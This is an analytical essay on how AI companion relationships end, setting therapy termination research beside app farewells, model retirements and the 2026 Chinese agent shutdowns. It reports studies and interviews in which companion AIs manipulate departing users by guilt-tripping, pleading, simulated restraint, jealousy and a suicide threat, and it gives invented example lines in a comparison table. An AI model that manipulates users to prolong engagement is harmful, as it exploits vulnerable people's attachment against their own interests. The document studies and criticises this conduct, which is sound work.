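The hardest conflict is between safety and the remedy that De Freitas and colleagues recommend, which is to let users return to the old version. A company that changes a companion to save money or suit current taste can offer the old version to anyone who wants it. But if the company made the change because the old version misses signs of suicide, restoring it brings back the danger, probably for the people most attached to it. In autumn 2025, OpenAI compromised by keeping GPT-4o available but moving some sensitive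 conversations to other models. This protected users in the conversations where GPT-4o's weaknesses mattered most, but those were also the conversations where attached users most wanted it.

Giving advance notice conflicts less with safety, since a provider can usually explain a change and set a date without keeping a dangerous version for long. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o in 2026. Yet #Keep4o posts peaked around that retirement, not in August 2025, when the model's removal surprised many users. Notice gives people time to organise as well as to say goodbye, so we can't judge from the number of posts which ending hurt more.

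## Leaving a companion by choice

Some people choose to leave a companion, unlike the ChatGPT users who knew when GPT-4o would be retired but had no say in it. Clients choose to leave therapists in much the same way, and therapists prepare for that decision. Research on termination gives some idea of what a good ending involves.

### How therapy ends

A CBT therapist usually brings up the ending at the start. She asks the driver what he wants to achieve and how long he thinks it will take, and reminds him of the plan as they go. Once he is driving again, she spaces the sessions out, first to once a month and then once a quarter, so he can try managing alone while help is still available. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe the aim as preparing clients to become their own "therapists". Psychoanalysts have been less confident about endings. Freud seems to have doubted that an analysis could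 ever be complete, and later analysts wrote mostly about the loss an ending brings.

Client and therapist often decide together to end therapy, but they can disagree about whether the work is done. In one study in the review, 44% of clients said therapy ended because they had reached their goals, while therapists gave that reason for only 26%. In another, 40% of treatments ended on time, 37% too early and 23% too late, and clients were less satisfied when treatment ended too early or too late. Outcomes tend to be better when both sides agree to end. A good ending may help, or it may be easy to agree on stopping when the client has recovered.

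John Norcross and three colleagues surveyed 65 experts from six schools of therapy about 80 things a therapist might do at the end of a successful treatment. According to a 2017 summary by the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, the experts largely agreed despite their different theories. They review what the client has gained and credit it to the client's own effort. They talk about how client and therapist feel about stopping, including any sense of loss. They also discuss the risk of relapse, plan how the client will use new skills, and leave open the option to return. Some schedule a break before the end to see how the client copes. The survey recorded expert opinion and didn't test whether clients treated this way do better. Bhatia (2017) notes in *Ending Therapy* that researchers have studied termination less than its importance deserves.

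Clients feel gratitude as well as loss when therapy ends, and a good ending can leave them more confident about coping alone. According to *How Does Therapy Harm?*, clients who had bad endings said that nobody reviewed the work with them, talked about feelings or made a plan for afterwards. In another article from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, researchers report that many clients asked about their treatment began by describing how it ended.

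Many clients leave therapy before a planned ending. *Premature discontinuation in adult psychotherapy* (2012) combined 669 studies of 83,834 clients and found that 19.7% dropped out, well below the 47% in a 1993 review. Clients who drop out tend to have had a weaker alliance with their therapist. *Dropout and therapeutic alliance* (2010) combined 11 studies of 1,301 people and found a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If alliance scores follow a bell curve, the average client who stayed had a stronger alliance than about 71% of those who left.

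Therapists may not expect a patient to leave. *The one that got away* followed an earlier study by the same team, in which therapists rated the alliance as good in most treatments, even when the patient dropped out. Some of those patients may have been withdrawing politely, as the driver did over the motorway. Others may have felt better, since clients who leave later in treatment without agreeing it with their therapist have sometimes reached their goals.

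### A helper that tries to become unnecessary

Therapy is meant to end, and each thing a client learns to do alone brings the last session nearer. A company that sells an AI companion by subscription earns more the longer a user stays. At a hypothetical price of $20 a month, a user who leaves after three months because she has made friends brings in $60, while one who stays for three years brings in $720. Advertising also gives the company a reason to prolong each conversation, because a longer one has room for more adverts.

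Therapists have a financial reason to keep clients too. *Premature Dropout From Psychotherapy* lists lost revenue among the costs of dropout for therapists in private practice. But therapists have ethics codes on termination, and the driver and his therapist agreed on a goal, so either of them can tell when they have finished. Her hours are also limited, so when he leaves she can give his to someone else, whereas a companion app can take on new users without losing old ones.

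### How companions answer a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested whether companion apps try to keep people from leaving a conversation. They had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps and, after four exchanges, send a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times on each app and sorted the companions' replies by hand.

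On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 13.5% on Chai, 26.5% on Character.AI, 31% on Replika, 57% on Talkie and 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It belongs to a public benefit corporation, focuses on well-being, and was the only app that sold no premium features.

The researchers then tested how these replies affect people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent it a goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read one of these replies from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

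| Reply to the goodbye | Share of goodbyes on the five apps | Further messages sent to Jessie | Reacted negatively, among those who wrote again | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | – | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 12.8% | 0.98 | 6% | 48 |
| Implies the companion will suffer | 7.9% | 0.93 | 21% | 70 |
| Presses for an answer | 7.4% | 1.46 | 11% | 60 |
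| Hints at something the user will miss | 5.8% | 3.60 | 4% | 43 |
| Restrains the user, for example by "grabbing" an arm | 5.0% | 1.59 | 33% | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 1.2% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

De Freitas and colleagues reported each tactic as a share of the manipulative replies. The table converts these figures to shares of all 1,000 goodbyes on the five apps. Some replies used more than one tactic.

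The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it sent about 15 times as many further messages as those who got a neutral goodbye. The ratio is large partly because almost nobody wrote again after a neutral goodbye. People who received the reply stayed for 98 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for those who got the neutral goodbye.

Much of the extra conversation consisted of people trying to leave. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply and found that 75% of people repeated that they were going, and 43% were polite about it. One participant kept reassuring a companion called Jessie, which had said it feared being alone. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic, but enjoyment explained none of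 them.

Guilt didn't explain the extra messages either, perhaps because people feel little obligation to a companion they met 15 minutes ago. In a further experiment, the hint worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, but both are far shorter than the months of evenings the widow spent with her Replika partner. These experiments therefore don't test De Freitas's prediction that pleading works better on more attached users.

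Pleading and restraint made people much more inclined to quit the app, but the hint did not. Competition between apps might therefore drive out the tactics people find most offensive while leaving the hint, which keeps them longest.

The audit measured how companions respond when a user logs off, which is more like the end of a therapy session than the end of treatment. It can't show whether any company planned these replies, which De Freitas and colleagues say could have come from developers' instructions, training for engagement or a side effect of training. In three sets of real conversations, between 12% and 23% contained a farewell, but the share passed half in some of the longest ones. The people most absorbed in a conversation are therefore the most likely to receive such a reply.

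Developers can now test for this behaviour. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for companions, includes a conversation in which Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite respects the user's wish to leave, but one example is little evidence of how often it does so.

### Young adults who tried to break up with an AI

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat history. Some participants used companion apps and others used general assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

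Many of the companions encouraged their users to stay in small ways, such as ending almost every message with a question, asking for reassurance that the user loved them, and saying they would always be there. Some went further. One woman's companion sent her jealous notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend. Another woman's AI boyfriend angrily blocked her when they argued, and winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more.

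In one case, a 21-year-old woman's companion on Character.AI became possessive, criticising her clothes and telling her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to end the relationship, it begged her to stay and threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship.

Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour a *relationship-based deceptive pattern*, a design that exploits people's impulse to build and maintain relationships to make them serve the product's interests instead of their own. The paid arguments fit this definition well. The suicide threat fits less easily, because it drove a customer away and because another user had based the character on a man in a book who has a mental illness. The model may have been playing a possessive man too faithfully. Even if so, a safeguard would still be needed,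 since the woman received the threat either way.

Follow-up questions are also ambiguous. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), which analysed about 47,000 turns of real conversation, found that Replika consistently asks vulnerable users questions and stays present. A good listener does the same. The questions become a problem when the user has finished talking or said goodbye.

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), Chen and Hiniker's other paper on the same 16 people, reports that seven had broken up with a companion and five of those had gone back. Some people drifted away because they no longer needed the relationship. One man lost interest after his exams, and a woman who had turned to an AI after a break-up deleted the app about two months later, when she was seeing her friends more. Others returned because they were lonely, and one compared being without her companion to taking drugs.

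A participant also complained of the opposite problem. Angry with her companion and wanting it to notice, she told it she was going to bed. It answered "Goodnight", which upset her more. A therapist would recognise this as a withdrawal and ask about it. A companion can miss a rupture if it accepts every goodbye, but questioning them all makes it hard to leave.

The study had only 16 volunteers, who chose which messages to share, so it can't show how common any of this is. But similar stories have appeared elsewhere. Tech Times UK's *'I Was Shaking and Crying'* (2026) retells the story of Martin, a Danish man in his fifties whose AI boyfriend answered his attempt to leave with "Keep me anyway". Martin knew he was reading generated text, but he still shook, cried and slept badly. The article also describes a four-week study of 72 ChatGPT users by Lisa Mühl and Jessica Szczuka, in which the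 chatbot started intimate exchanges unprompted. This didn't make people feel closer to it.

Stopping doesn't seem to make people lonelier on average, at least when they give up AI in general. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, people who stopped using AI for two weeks were still less lonely than the control group two weeks after they could use it again. They also reported using AI less, although the ChatGPT records some of them shared showed no significant drop.

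### One goodbye, handled in two ways

Suppose the widow has had the same year of conversations with either a bereavement therapist or an AI partner. In both cases, she says, "I think I'm ready to stop. I have choir now, and my sister and I talk every Sunday."

The therapist first makes sure that the widow isn't leaving because of something that went wrong between them, and then they agree on three more sessions. The retention-driven companion can respond only at the moment of the goodbye. Its lines below combine tactics from the audit and the interviews, and no app is known to use them all.

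| What comes up | Therapist | Retention-driven companion |
|---|---|---|
| Her decision | "What makes this feel like the right time?" | "So soon? I thought we were happy." |
| What has changed | "In spring you couldn't face ringing your sister. You did that yourself." | "You only managed it because you had me." |
| Feelings about stopping | "I'll miss our talks, and I'm pleased for you." | "I don't know what I am without you." |
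| The next anniversary | "How would you like to spend the day, and who could you ring?" | "Who will hold you that night if I'm gone?" |
| The last words | "You can come back if you need to. Goodbye." | "Wait. There's something I never told you." |

The therapist and the companion both express feelings, and both delay the widow's departure with a question. But the widow can settle the matter by answering the therapist's question, and the therapist expresses sadness without asking her to do anything about it. The therapist also brings up the anniversary to help the widow think of other people she could turn to, while the companion brings it up to suggest that there is nobody else.

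A companion could say most of what the therapist says in this conversation. It has a record of the year, so it could remind the widow of the phone call and help her plan for the anniversary. But it should leave out the line about missing their talks. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companions, advises designers to let conversations end naturally and to keep the AI from expressing neediness or distress when a user leaves. The same advice would suit the widow. "I'm glad these evenings helped" would be warm enough without making her feel that she had abandoned someone.

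### The objection from friendship

Some adults may not want an ending at all. The widow, for example, may simply enjoy her evenings with her AI partner. Without an agreed goal, there is no point at which their work is done. Nobody expects friends to work towards not needing each other, and it would be as strange for a companion to keep encouraging her to leave as it would be for a friend.

In *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), five deeply involved users said losing their companion would feel like a bereavement. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyzed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Of these posts, 71% mentioned no harm and 9.5% described emotional dependence or addiction. The figures probably understate the harm, because people who had a bad experience may have left the community or never joined it. Even so, they make it hard to argue that every such relationship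 should end.

Therapy's norm suits people who came to a companion with a limited need. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) describes someone who used a therapeutic chat every day for six months to make sense of social situations and then found they no longer needed it. Other people's use grew, or dwindled to an occasional visit. *"Death" of a Chatbot* criticises platforms for treating all relationships as indefinite by default, and reports that clearly final endings chosen by users helped them find closure. It also argues that companions should serve as bridges to human relationships. That is a reasonable aim for someone who wants more human company, but an adult who is content with what she has is entitled to decline it.

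The comparison with friendship doesn't excuse the way some companions respond to a goodbye. A friend might ask you to stay for another drink, but one who grabbed your arm or threatened suicide whenever you tried to leave would soon worry you. A friend who says she will be lonely is also usually telling the truth, whereas researchers had taken Jessie's pleas from other apps.

The objection also relies on people's choices as evidence of what they want. Those choices are weaker evidence if the product interferes with them, and people stayed longer with Jessie without enjoying it more. But an extra minute or so at the end of a chat can't explain a relationship that lasts for years. Most long-term users probably stay because they like their companion.

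The remaining criticism is narrower than the claim that companions should make themselves unnecessary. A companion should accept a goodbye, whether for the night or for good, without claiming to suffer or sending messages afterwards to win the user back. Its maker shouldn't charge for arguments the companion starts. If the user came with a purpose, the companion should bring it up from time to time and say when it seems to have been met.

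None of this would help the graduate student who asks ChatGPT four times a day whether his friends are annoyed with him, because he never tries to leave. Being a good friend to him may require more than a polite goodbye. A good friend who had answered the same question all week would eventually point out that he keeps asking it, and suggest that he ring his brother.

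## Shutdowns and the grief that follows

Therapy sometimes stops for reasons that have nothing to do with the client. A therapist treating a driver's fear of the motorway may move to another city, fall ill or die while the driver is still afraid. Therapists call this forced termination. It is the closest thing in their work to the shutdown of an AI companion, in which a provider removes the companion or a user's access to it.

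### When a therapist can't carry on

Forced endings are hard to study. Researchers can't assign therapists to leave, and the clients most hurt by the loss may not return to fill in a questionnaire. The most useful figures are on transfers at the German clinic described earlier, and they cover only patients who continued with a new therapist.

Under Standard 3.12 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists should make reasonable efforts to plan for clients' care in case illness, death, relocation or retirement interrupts it. Under Standard 10.09, those who work for a clinic or other employer should settle in advance who will look after their clients if the job ends, putting the clients' welfare first. Under Standard 10.10, a psychologist should end treatment when the client no longer needs it, isn't likely to benefit from it or is being harmed by it. Before stopping,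 she should normally discuss the ending with the client and suggest other therapists where appropriate. Many therapists also write a professional will, which names a colleague to contact clients and take charge of records.

If the driver's therapist died, a colleague would ring him, tell him what had happened and help him find someone else. He might not like the new therapist, and might give up, but someone would have had the job of thinking about what he needed next. Companies that run AI companions have no professional code that gives anyone this job.

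### Soulmate, Moxie and Woebot

Do and colleagues report that when the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, its users had about a week's notice and no help moving elsewhere. The researcher Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 of them around the time of the closure. Most described a loss that was both emotional and technological, often calling it a death, and many tried to recreate their companion on another platform. According to *"Death" of a Chatbot*, some users held digital funerals. People who answer a researcher's questions in an app's last days are likely to be among its most attached users, so Banks's study shows what the loss can be like but not how common it is.

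Moxie was a robot for children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children. It depended on servers run by its maker, Embodied, which closed after a funding round collapsed. Cagiltay and colleagues, as summarised by Do and colleagues, found that the closure left families with a heavy emotional and technical burden. A parent might have had to explain to a six-year-old why the robot would soon stop talking, and then work out how to install OpenMoxie, the software Embodied released to keep the robot's basic functions working.

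Woebot's app closed in June 2025. Of these three closures, this one most resembles the forced termination of therapy, because Woebot's users were working through treatment exercises. A referral to another treatment would also have made the most sense for them. No study seems to have followed them afterwards.

### China's rules and the closures of July 2026

The largest closure so far was probably in China. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, gives the full text. The measures cover services that imitate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, workplace assistants and teaching tools that don't offer such interaction.

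The first article lists the measures' aims as healthy development of the industry, national security, the public interest and the protection of people's rights. According to 程 (2026) in the Beijing News report *告别“赛博恋人”？*, an official of the Cyberspace Administration named the dangers as harm to minors, risks to information security, threats to people's lives and health, and ethical problems. The official also saw great potential in companionship for older people, which the measures encourage.

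Several articles address problems that therapists would recognise. Article 8 bans flattering users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Article 19 requires that users can easily leave a conversation and forbids prolonging it to keep them there, which would rule out most of the manipulative goodbyes described in the previous section. Article 14 bans virtual partners and relatives for minors. Two articles concern endings. Article 16 requires providers to let users copy their chat records, and Article 20 requires notice before a service stops or, if that is impossible, a prompt announcement.

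No article of the rules orders a company to take away an adult's companion, but ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of China's main AI apps, removed the feature that let people create their own characters, known as agents. Tencent's Yuanbao had dropped a similar one on 30 June. Doubao's notice mentioned only "product function adjustments". In *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别"野蛮生长"*, 宋 and 温 (2026) interviewed Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, who blamed the cost of compliance and the vagueness of "sustained emotional interaction". The fines are small for companies of this size, at most 200,000 yuan (about $29,000) even when someone comes to harm. But regulators can also order a service to stop, and a company that can't tell which of its millions of agents break the rules may prefer to remove them all.

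Doubao and Qwen closed their agents on different terms. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reports that on 3 July Doubao gave users 12 days' notice that agents would go offline on the 15th. Qwen's notice came the next morning. It gave six days for user-made and human-like agents and 11 for the rest, after which users would lose their settings and past conversations. Doubao's users could view and export theirs until 15 October, according to Ma and Zhang (2026) in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that they could also move their characters to Maoxiang, a sister app. Sixth Tone dates Qwen's closure to 15 July.

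凤凰网's feature *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer", 2026) follows several of the users. Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant, asked her agent, Ai Rui, what they should have for dinner, and he said he wanted her beef stew. When she wrote back telling him to wait for her to get home, the app replied that it couldn't deliver the message because the agent no longer existed. She had known the shutdown date but had been too busy to think about it. Zhan Wei found out three days after the shutdown, when she opened the app to talk about a relative who had just died.

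### Ambiguous loss and disenfranchised grief

Two ideas from grief research help describe these reactions. *Ambiguous loss*, a term from the family therapist Pauline Boss, is a loss without a clear ending, because the lost figure is still partly present or might return. The family of a missing soldier can't be sure that he is dead, and the husband of a woman with advanced dementia lives with someone who no longer knows him. *Disenfranchised grief*, a term from the grief researcher Kenneth Doka, is grief that others do not recognise as legitimate.

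Disenfranchised grief describes the response to the Chinese closures well. Several people in 凤凰网's feature stopped mentioning their agents after others reacted with incomprehension or contempt. One woman's mother thought her daughter was delusional. In public, many protesters insisted that they were defending their digital intellectual property and had no emotional dependence on their agents. They seem to have thought people would listen to a complaint about property but not to grief.

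When the widow's husband died, there was a funeral and her neighbours brought food. If Replika closed, she would get a notice on a screen, and somebody might laugh if she mentioned it at choir. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that users can recover only when others acknowledge their distress. That is probably too strong, since some people recover from private losses alone, but it explains why secrecy could make a shutdown harder to bear.

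Ambiguous loss fits some shutdowns better than others. For three months after July, a Doubao user could read everything her agent had written but could not get a reply from him. She could move his description to another app, where he might or might not be the same. Rumours circulated in the comments that the closure was temporary. This loss was ambiguous in exactly Boss's sense. Qwen's terms left less room for doubt, but they may have been crueller because users also lost their conversations.

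Users themselves more often speak of a death or a break-up. Both comparisons capture part of what happens.

| | Bereavement | Break-up | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ends the relationship | Usually nobody | One or both partners | The provider |
| Whether the other still exists | No | Yes | Perhaps, as records or a copy elsewhere |
| Whether it could resume | No | Sometimes | If the provider relents or the user rebuilds it |
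| Whether others recognise the loss | Usually | Usually | Rarely |

Grief after a shutdown resembles bereavement in that users hold funerals and feel that a particular someone is gone. Unlike a dead husband, however, a companion sometimes comes back after a petition, as GPT-4o did within days. The grief also resembles that of a break-up, because users hope to get back together, but nobody in the relationship has decided to leave. Users can direct their anger at a third party instead. One man in the Chinese feature ordered 500 grams of cow dung for delivery to the platform's founder.

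Forced termination is a closer comparison than either, since an outside event separates two parties who would have continued. But it is also imperfect. If a clinic closes and the driver's therapist takes a job in another town, he can picture her working there, while the widow would have no place to picture her companion after a shutdown.

### How people explain the ending to themselves

After the same shutdown, some users grieve for months and others look for a new app that day. For *"Death" of a Chatbot*, researchers at the MIT Media Lab used a language model to find posts about endings in five Reddit communities, then read about 800 of them closely. They concluded that users' reactions depended less on what had technically happened than on how the users explained it.

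Users' reactions varied with how human the companion seemed and what they blamed for the loss. People who referred to the companion by name and as "she" wrote about heartbreak, while those who used "it" mostly wrote about bad service. Users who blamed the platform often believed that their companion was intact behind the restrictions and tried to rescue it, whereas those who thought the companion itself had changed tended to look back on what they had lost.

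Users' responses also depended on whether the loss seemed final. Those who thought they could undo it kept trying to. One had archived conversations, letters and memories and fed them to new versions of her companion, knowing that each would glitch and "die again". She called herself addicted. Users who thought the loss was final were more likely to reflect on the relationship and move on. This fits the idea of ambiguous loss, in which people can't finish mourning someone they may get back.

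People who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. They knew who had made the decision and why, so they had nothing to investigate. One user realized through her companion that she was transgender and came out to people around her. She then left because she didn't want to spend the life she had gained in a digital space. She wrote that leaving hurt, and she posted a farewell rather than a request for help.

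Choosing to leave may not have brought the closure, since people tend to leave when they are ready. The researchers also read posts rather than following people over time, so they may have missed people who left and regretted it, then posted about something else or went back without posting. Most of the young adults in Chen and Hiniker's interviews who broke up with an AI later went back. Still, if uncertainty keeps people from moving on, a provider can easily reduce it by saying plainly what is ending, who decided it and whether it could ever come back.

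### Thirty disruptions compared

Do and colleagues looked for features that make a disruption worse. They sorted their 30 cases into six types by what the provider changed.

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of a service, character or model | 11 | Soulmate closes |
| Less interaction or less stored history | 7 | Chai shows only the last 14 days of chat |
| Narrower range of permitted conversation | 5 | ChatGPT sends sensitive conversations to other models |
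| New underlying model | 4 | Character.AI introduces a model that users find repetitive |
| Loss of one way to reach the companion | 2 | SpicyChat leaves the iPhone App Store |
| Removal of a feature | 1 | Replika drops erotic roleplay |

Half of the cases had to do with safety or regulation, 11 were commercial and five came from ordinary product development, with one case counted twice. Of the 11 withdrawals, six were for commercial reasons and five for safety or regulation.

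They then scored each case high or low on four risks, using only facts a company could know beforehand. Soulmate, for example, vanished, so the relationship could not continue (high). The app served general users rather than children or patients (low). Its users had about a week's notice (low), and the company offered no way to save or move a companion (high). The Chinese closures came too late for the study, but their scores in the last two columns follow the same rules.

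| Risk | High if | High among the 30 | Soulmate | Doubao | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | The change removes or restricts something the relationship relied on | 22 | High | High | High |
| Population vulnerability | It directly affects children, patients or another group known to be at risk | 9 | Low | Low | Low |
| Communication deficit | Users couldn't learn beforehand what would change and when | 20 | Low | Low | Low |
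| Transition-support deficit | The provider offers no practical help, such as export or migration | 22 | High | Low | High |

The scores are crude. Qwen's six days count the same as two months would, and Doubao gets full credit for an export tool that made people select messages one at a time. Doubao's low score for vulnerability is also surprising, since some of the protesters were minors.

To measure reactions, Do and colleagues used the 19 cases with a clear date and an active Reddit community, which gave them about 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after. Software classified each one for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and scored the emotional tone of its grief-related words. For each case and each measure, the model was in essence:

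*y* = *a* + *bt* + *cx* + *D*(*θ* + *ψt*)

Here *y* is the expected level on day *t*, *a* is the community's usual level, and *b* is the existing trend. The term *cx* accounts for what was happening at the same time in three unrelated communities, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. *D* is 0 before the disruption and 1 from that day on, so *θ* is the immediate jump and *ψ* is the change in the daily trend afterwards. The model estimated all 19 cases together and allowed the jump and the later trend to vary with the four risks.

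The table shows changes in the odds that a post expressed each kind of distress. A dash means the researchers found no effect clear enough to keep.

| Expression | Average jump | Extra jump if discontinuity was high | Extra jump without transition support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10.1% | – | – |
| Stress | 5.8% | 12.3% | – |
| Suicidal thoughts | 11.5% | 45.6% | – |
| Loneliness | – | 35.2% | 49.2% |
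| Depression | – | 9.7% | 7.7% |

These percentages are relative increases, so the absolute increases can be small. If 20 posts in every 1,000 expressed suicidal thoughts before a disruption, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the number to about 22. Two more such posts per 1,000 would still matter in a community with tens of thousands of members. The estimates are also imprecise. The extra 45.6% could plausibly be anything from 10% to 91%, and the 49.2% anything from 7% to 108%.

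The figure for suicidal thoughts needs particular care because the classifier relies on words and short phrases learned from a forum for suicidal people, and users whose companion has vanished write a great deal about death. It might label a post saying that a company had killed someone's partner as suicidal when the writer was only furious. Such mistakes would be most common after the disruptions with the largest jumps in the figure. Grief-related language became more intense when discontinuity was high, as expected, but also more positive, perhaps because people were posting affectionate tributes.

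Without transition support, the extra loneliness shrank by about 4% a day, so on these estimates it would be gone in roughly ten days. Suicidal expression showed no clear decline within the two weeks. The study stopped there, but grief for a person often lasts far longer.

Population vulnerability made no clear difference to any measure. This doesn't show that children and patients cope as well as everyone else, because few cases scored high for vulnerability and young children don't post on Reddit.

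### What an orderly ending would include

Therapy practice suggests that a good forced ending includes notice, the client's records, a farewell and a referral. The evidence that they help companion users is stronger for some of these than for others.

Only advance notice has been tested in an experiment. Kim and colleagues, whose work Do and colleagues summarise, ended people's immersive interaction with an AI either suddenly or after a warning. People who were warned felt less loss, and the difference was greatest among those who were more attached. In the 30-case study, poor communication did not clearly worsen the immediate jump in any kind of distress. It was associated only with depression rising by an extra 1.4% a day, or about a fifth over two weeks, and even that could be due to chance. A warning may help each user a little without changing the tone of a whole forum, or many of the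 warnings may have been too short. The model also used one date for each case, so it couldn't separate distress at the announcement from distress at the closure.

Notice also has to reach people. Zhan Wei missed hers because she hadn't opened the app in those weeks, and an email or text message might have reached her. China's Article 20 sets no minimum notice period, so Qwen's six days' notice may well have satisfied it.

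The evidence that records help is indirect. Transition support was associated with less loneliness and depression at the start, but Do and colleagues counted any of several measures as support, including export, refunds, temporary access to an old model and mental health resources, so we can't tell from this result which of them worked. Companies that plan their closures carefully may also differ in other ways. How easy it is to export data surely matters. Another of the Chinese users, Xiao Jing, had talked for 673 days to a character someone else had created, and the official tool wouldn't transfer any of her conversations. Three days before the closure, Xue Hanlin, a graduate student at Peking University, released a free tool that exported people's data for them.

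Users most often say they missed having a chance to say goodbye. Some made their own farewells, including a woman called Yezi in the Chinese feature, who spent the last days on an imaginary world tour with her agent, from the Norwegian fjords to the lions of the Maasai Mara. In the British steering trials, few of those who stayed to say goodbye felt worse for it unless their chatbot had been cold. This is some evidence that offering a farewell does little harm, but the participants had known their chatbot for a month at most, and nobody has tested whether a goodbye shortens grief.

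The farewell would need careful wording, because a companion that pleaded for its life would make it one more manipulative goodbye. The companion might tell the widow, "The company is closing this service on 15 July, and I won't be available after that. It isn't because of anything you did. You can save our conversations from the menu. Would you like to look back at the year, or just do the crossword?" Abandoned patients often wonder whether they caused the ending, so the companion tells her that she didn't. It also lets her skip a formal goodbye.

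Referral has the least evidence. Woebot's users would be referred to another treatment, but it is unclear what a companion's users should be referred to. ByteDance in effect referred Doubao's users to another of its own products, which is convenient for the company and may be what many users wanted. A therapist would ask what the client was getting from the relationship and who else could provide some of it. The widow has a sister and a choir, and a reminder of both might help her more than a link to a rival app. Someone in danger needs a crisis line and preferably a person. Article 13 of the Chinese measures already requires providers to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is clearly at risk, and the weeks around a shutdown seem an obvious time to watch for such risk.

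### Whether saving a companion prolongs dependence

Helping people keep or move a companion could also keep them attached to something that was doing them no good. *"Death" of a Chatbot* warns that "continuing bonds", the practice of staying connected to the dead through keepsakes and rituals, could feed rumination in people who have lost an AI. It proposes designing companions from the start to have a natural end. In its mock-ups, the companion is a cloud that eventually suggests parting and tells the user that the skills practised together "leave with you, not with me". The researchers haven't tested these designs on users.

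One of Sixth Tone's interviewees is an example of this worry. She had built an agent on Doubao to resemble her ex-boyfriend, using recordings of his voice, and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. It made her cling to the past. When Doubao closed its agents, she moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another copy elsewhere, but neither felt the same. She may be the same woman as Yezi in the Chinese feature, whose story also involves an ex-boyfriend and 35,000 messages. Yezi's rebuilt agent has lost its sense of time and no longer seems to have a life of its own, but she is happy because he is still around. Whether she is recovering or relapsing depends on what her evenings with him keep her from doing.

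Reading old conversations is different from carrying on the relationship. Widows keep letters, and people don't usually call that dependence. The psychologists Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut describe healthy grieving as moving back and forth between facing the loss and getting on with life. Cheng Yu, who decided against moving Ai Rui, seems to do this. She reads her old chats with him at night until she falls asleep, and runs a restaurant during the day.

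A running copy is riskier because it can postpone the ending indefinitely, especially for users who keep repairing it. The evidence for transition support covers only two weeks, so it can't show whether migration leaves people better or worse off after a year. Until that is known, it makes sense to give everyone their records and let adults decide whether to migrate. Withholding records to discourage dependence would hurt people like the widow, who wasn't dependent, and would do little to stop determined users, who can take screenshots.

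If a provider or regulator thinks that users have become too dependent, the companion could be made gradually less available, much as therapists space out sessions towards the end of therapy. This would be gentler than closing the service with 12 days' notice, though no company seems to have tried it. Some users may also be better off after an abrupt closure, as the trial in which people gave up AI for two weeks might suggest, but those people had agreed to stop and knew they could have it back.

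The graduate student would hardly notice a shutdown. If ChatGPT disappeared, he would paste his friend's next message into another chatbot that afternoon. He would need no farewell or export tool, and he would still be asking four times a day.

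## Benefit and harm among adolescents

Adults usually decide for themselves to see a therapist, but teenagers often go because an adult is worried about them. Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl has stopped going to school and her father takes her to a therapist. The father wants her back in class by January, and the girl wants him to stop asking about it. The therapist has to agree on goals with both of them, but if the therapist sides too openly with the father, the girl may stop talking.

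### The alliance in youth therapy

A good alliance predicts improvement in young clients too, but less strongly than in adults. The youth figures below come from *A three-level meta-analysis on the alliance-outcome association in child and adolescent psychotherapy* (2023), which combined 99 studies. The adult figure is for face-to-face therapy and comes from Fluckiger, Wampold and Horvath (2018).

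| What was correlated | *r* |
|---|---|
| Adult's alliance with the therapist, and the adult's outcome | 0.28 |
| Child's alliance with the therapist, and the child's outcome | 0.17 |
| Parent's alliance with the therapist, and the child's outcome | 0.13 |
| Parent's alliance with the therapist, and the parent's outcome | 0.24 |
| Agreement between child and therapist about their alliance, and outcomes | 0.21 |

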